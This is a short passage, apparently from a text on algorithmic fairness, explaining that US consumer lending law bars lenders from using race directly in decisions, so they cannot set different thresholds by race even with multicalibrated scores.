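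Both methods need to know each person's group when the lender decides. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that in American consumer lending, using race directly in these decisions is illegal, although lenders may use demographic information to design and audit the process. A US lender therefore could not set different thresholds for Black and white applicants, even if its scores were perfectly multicalibrated for both groups.
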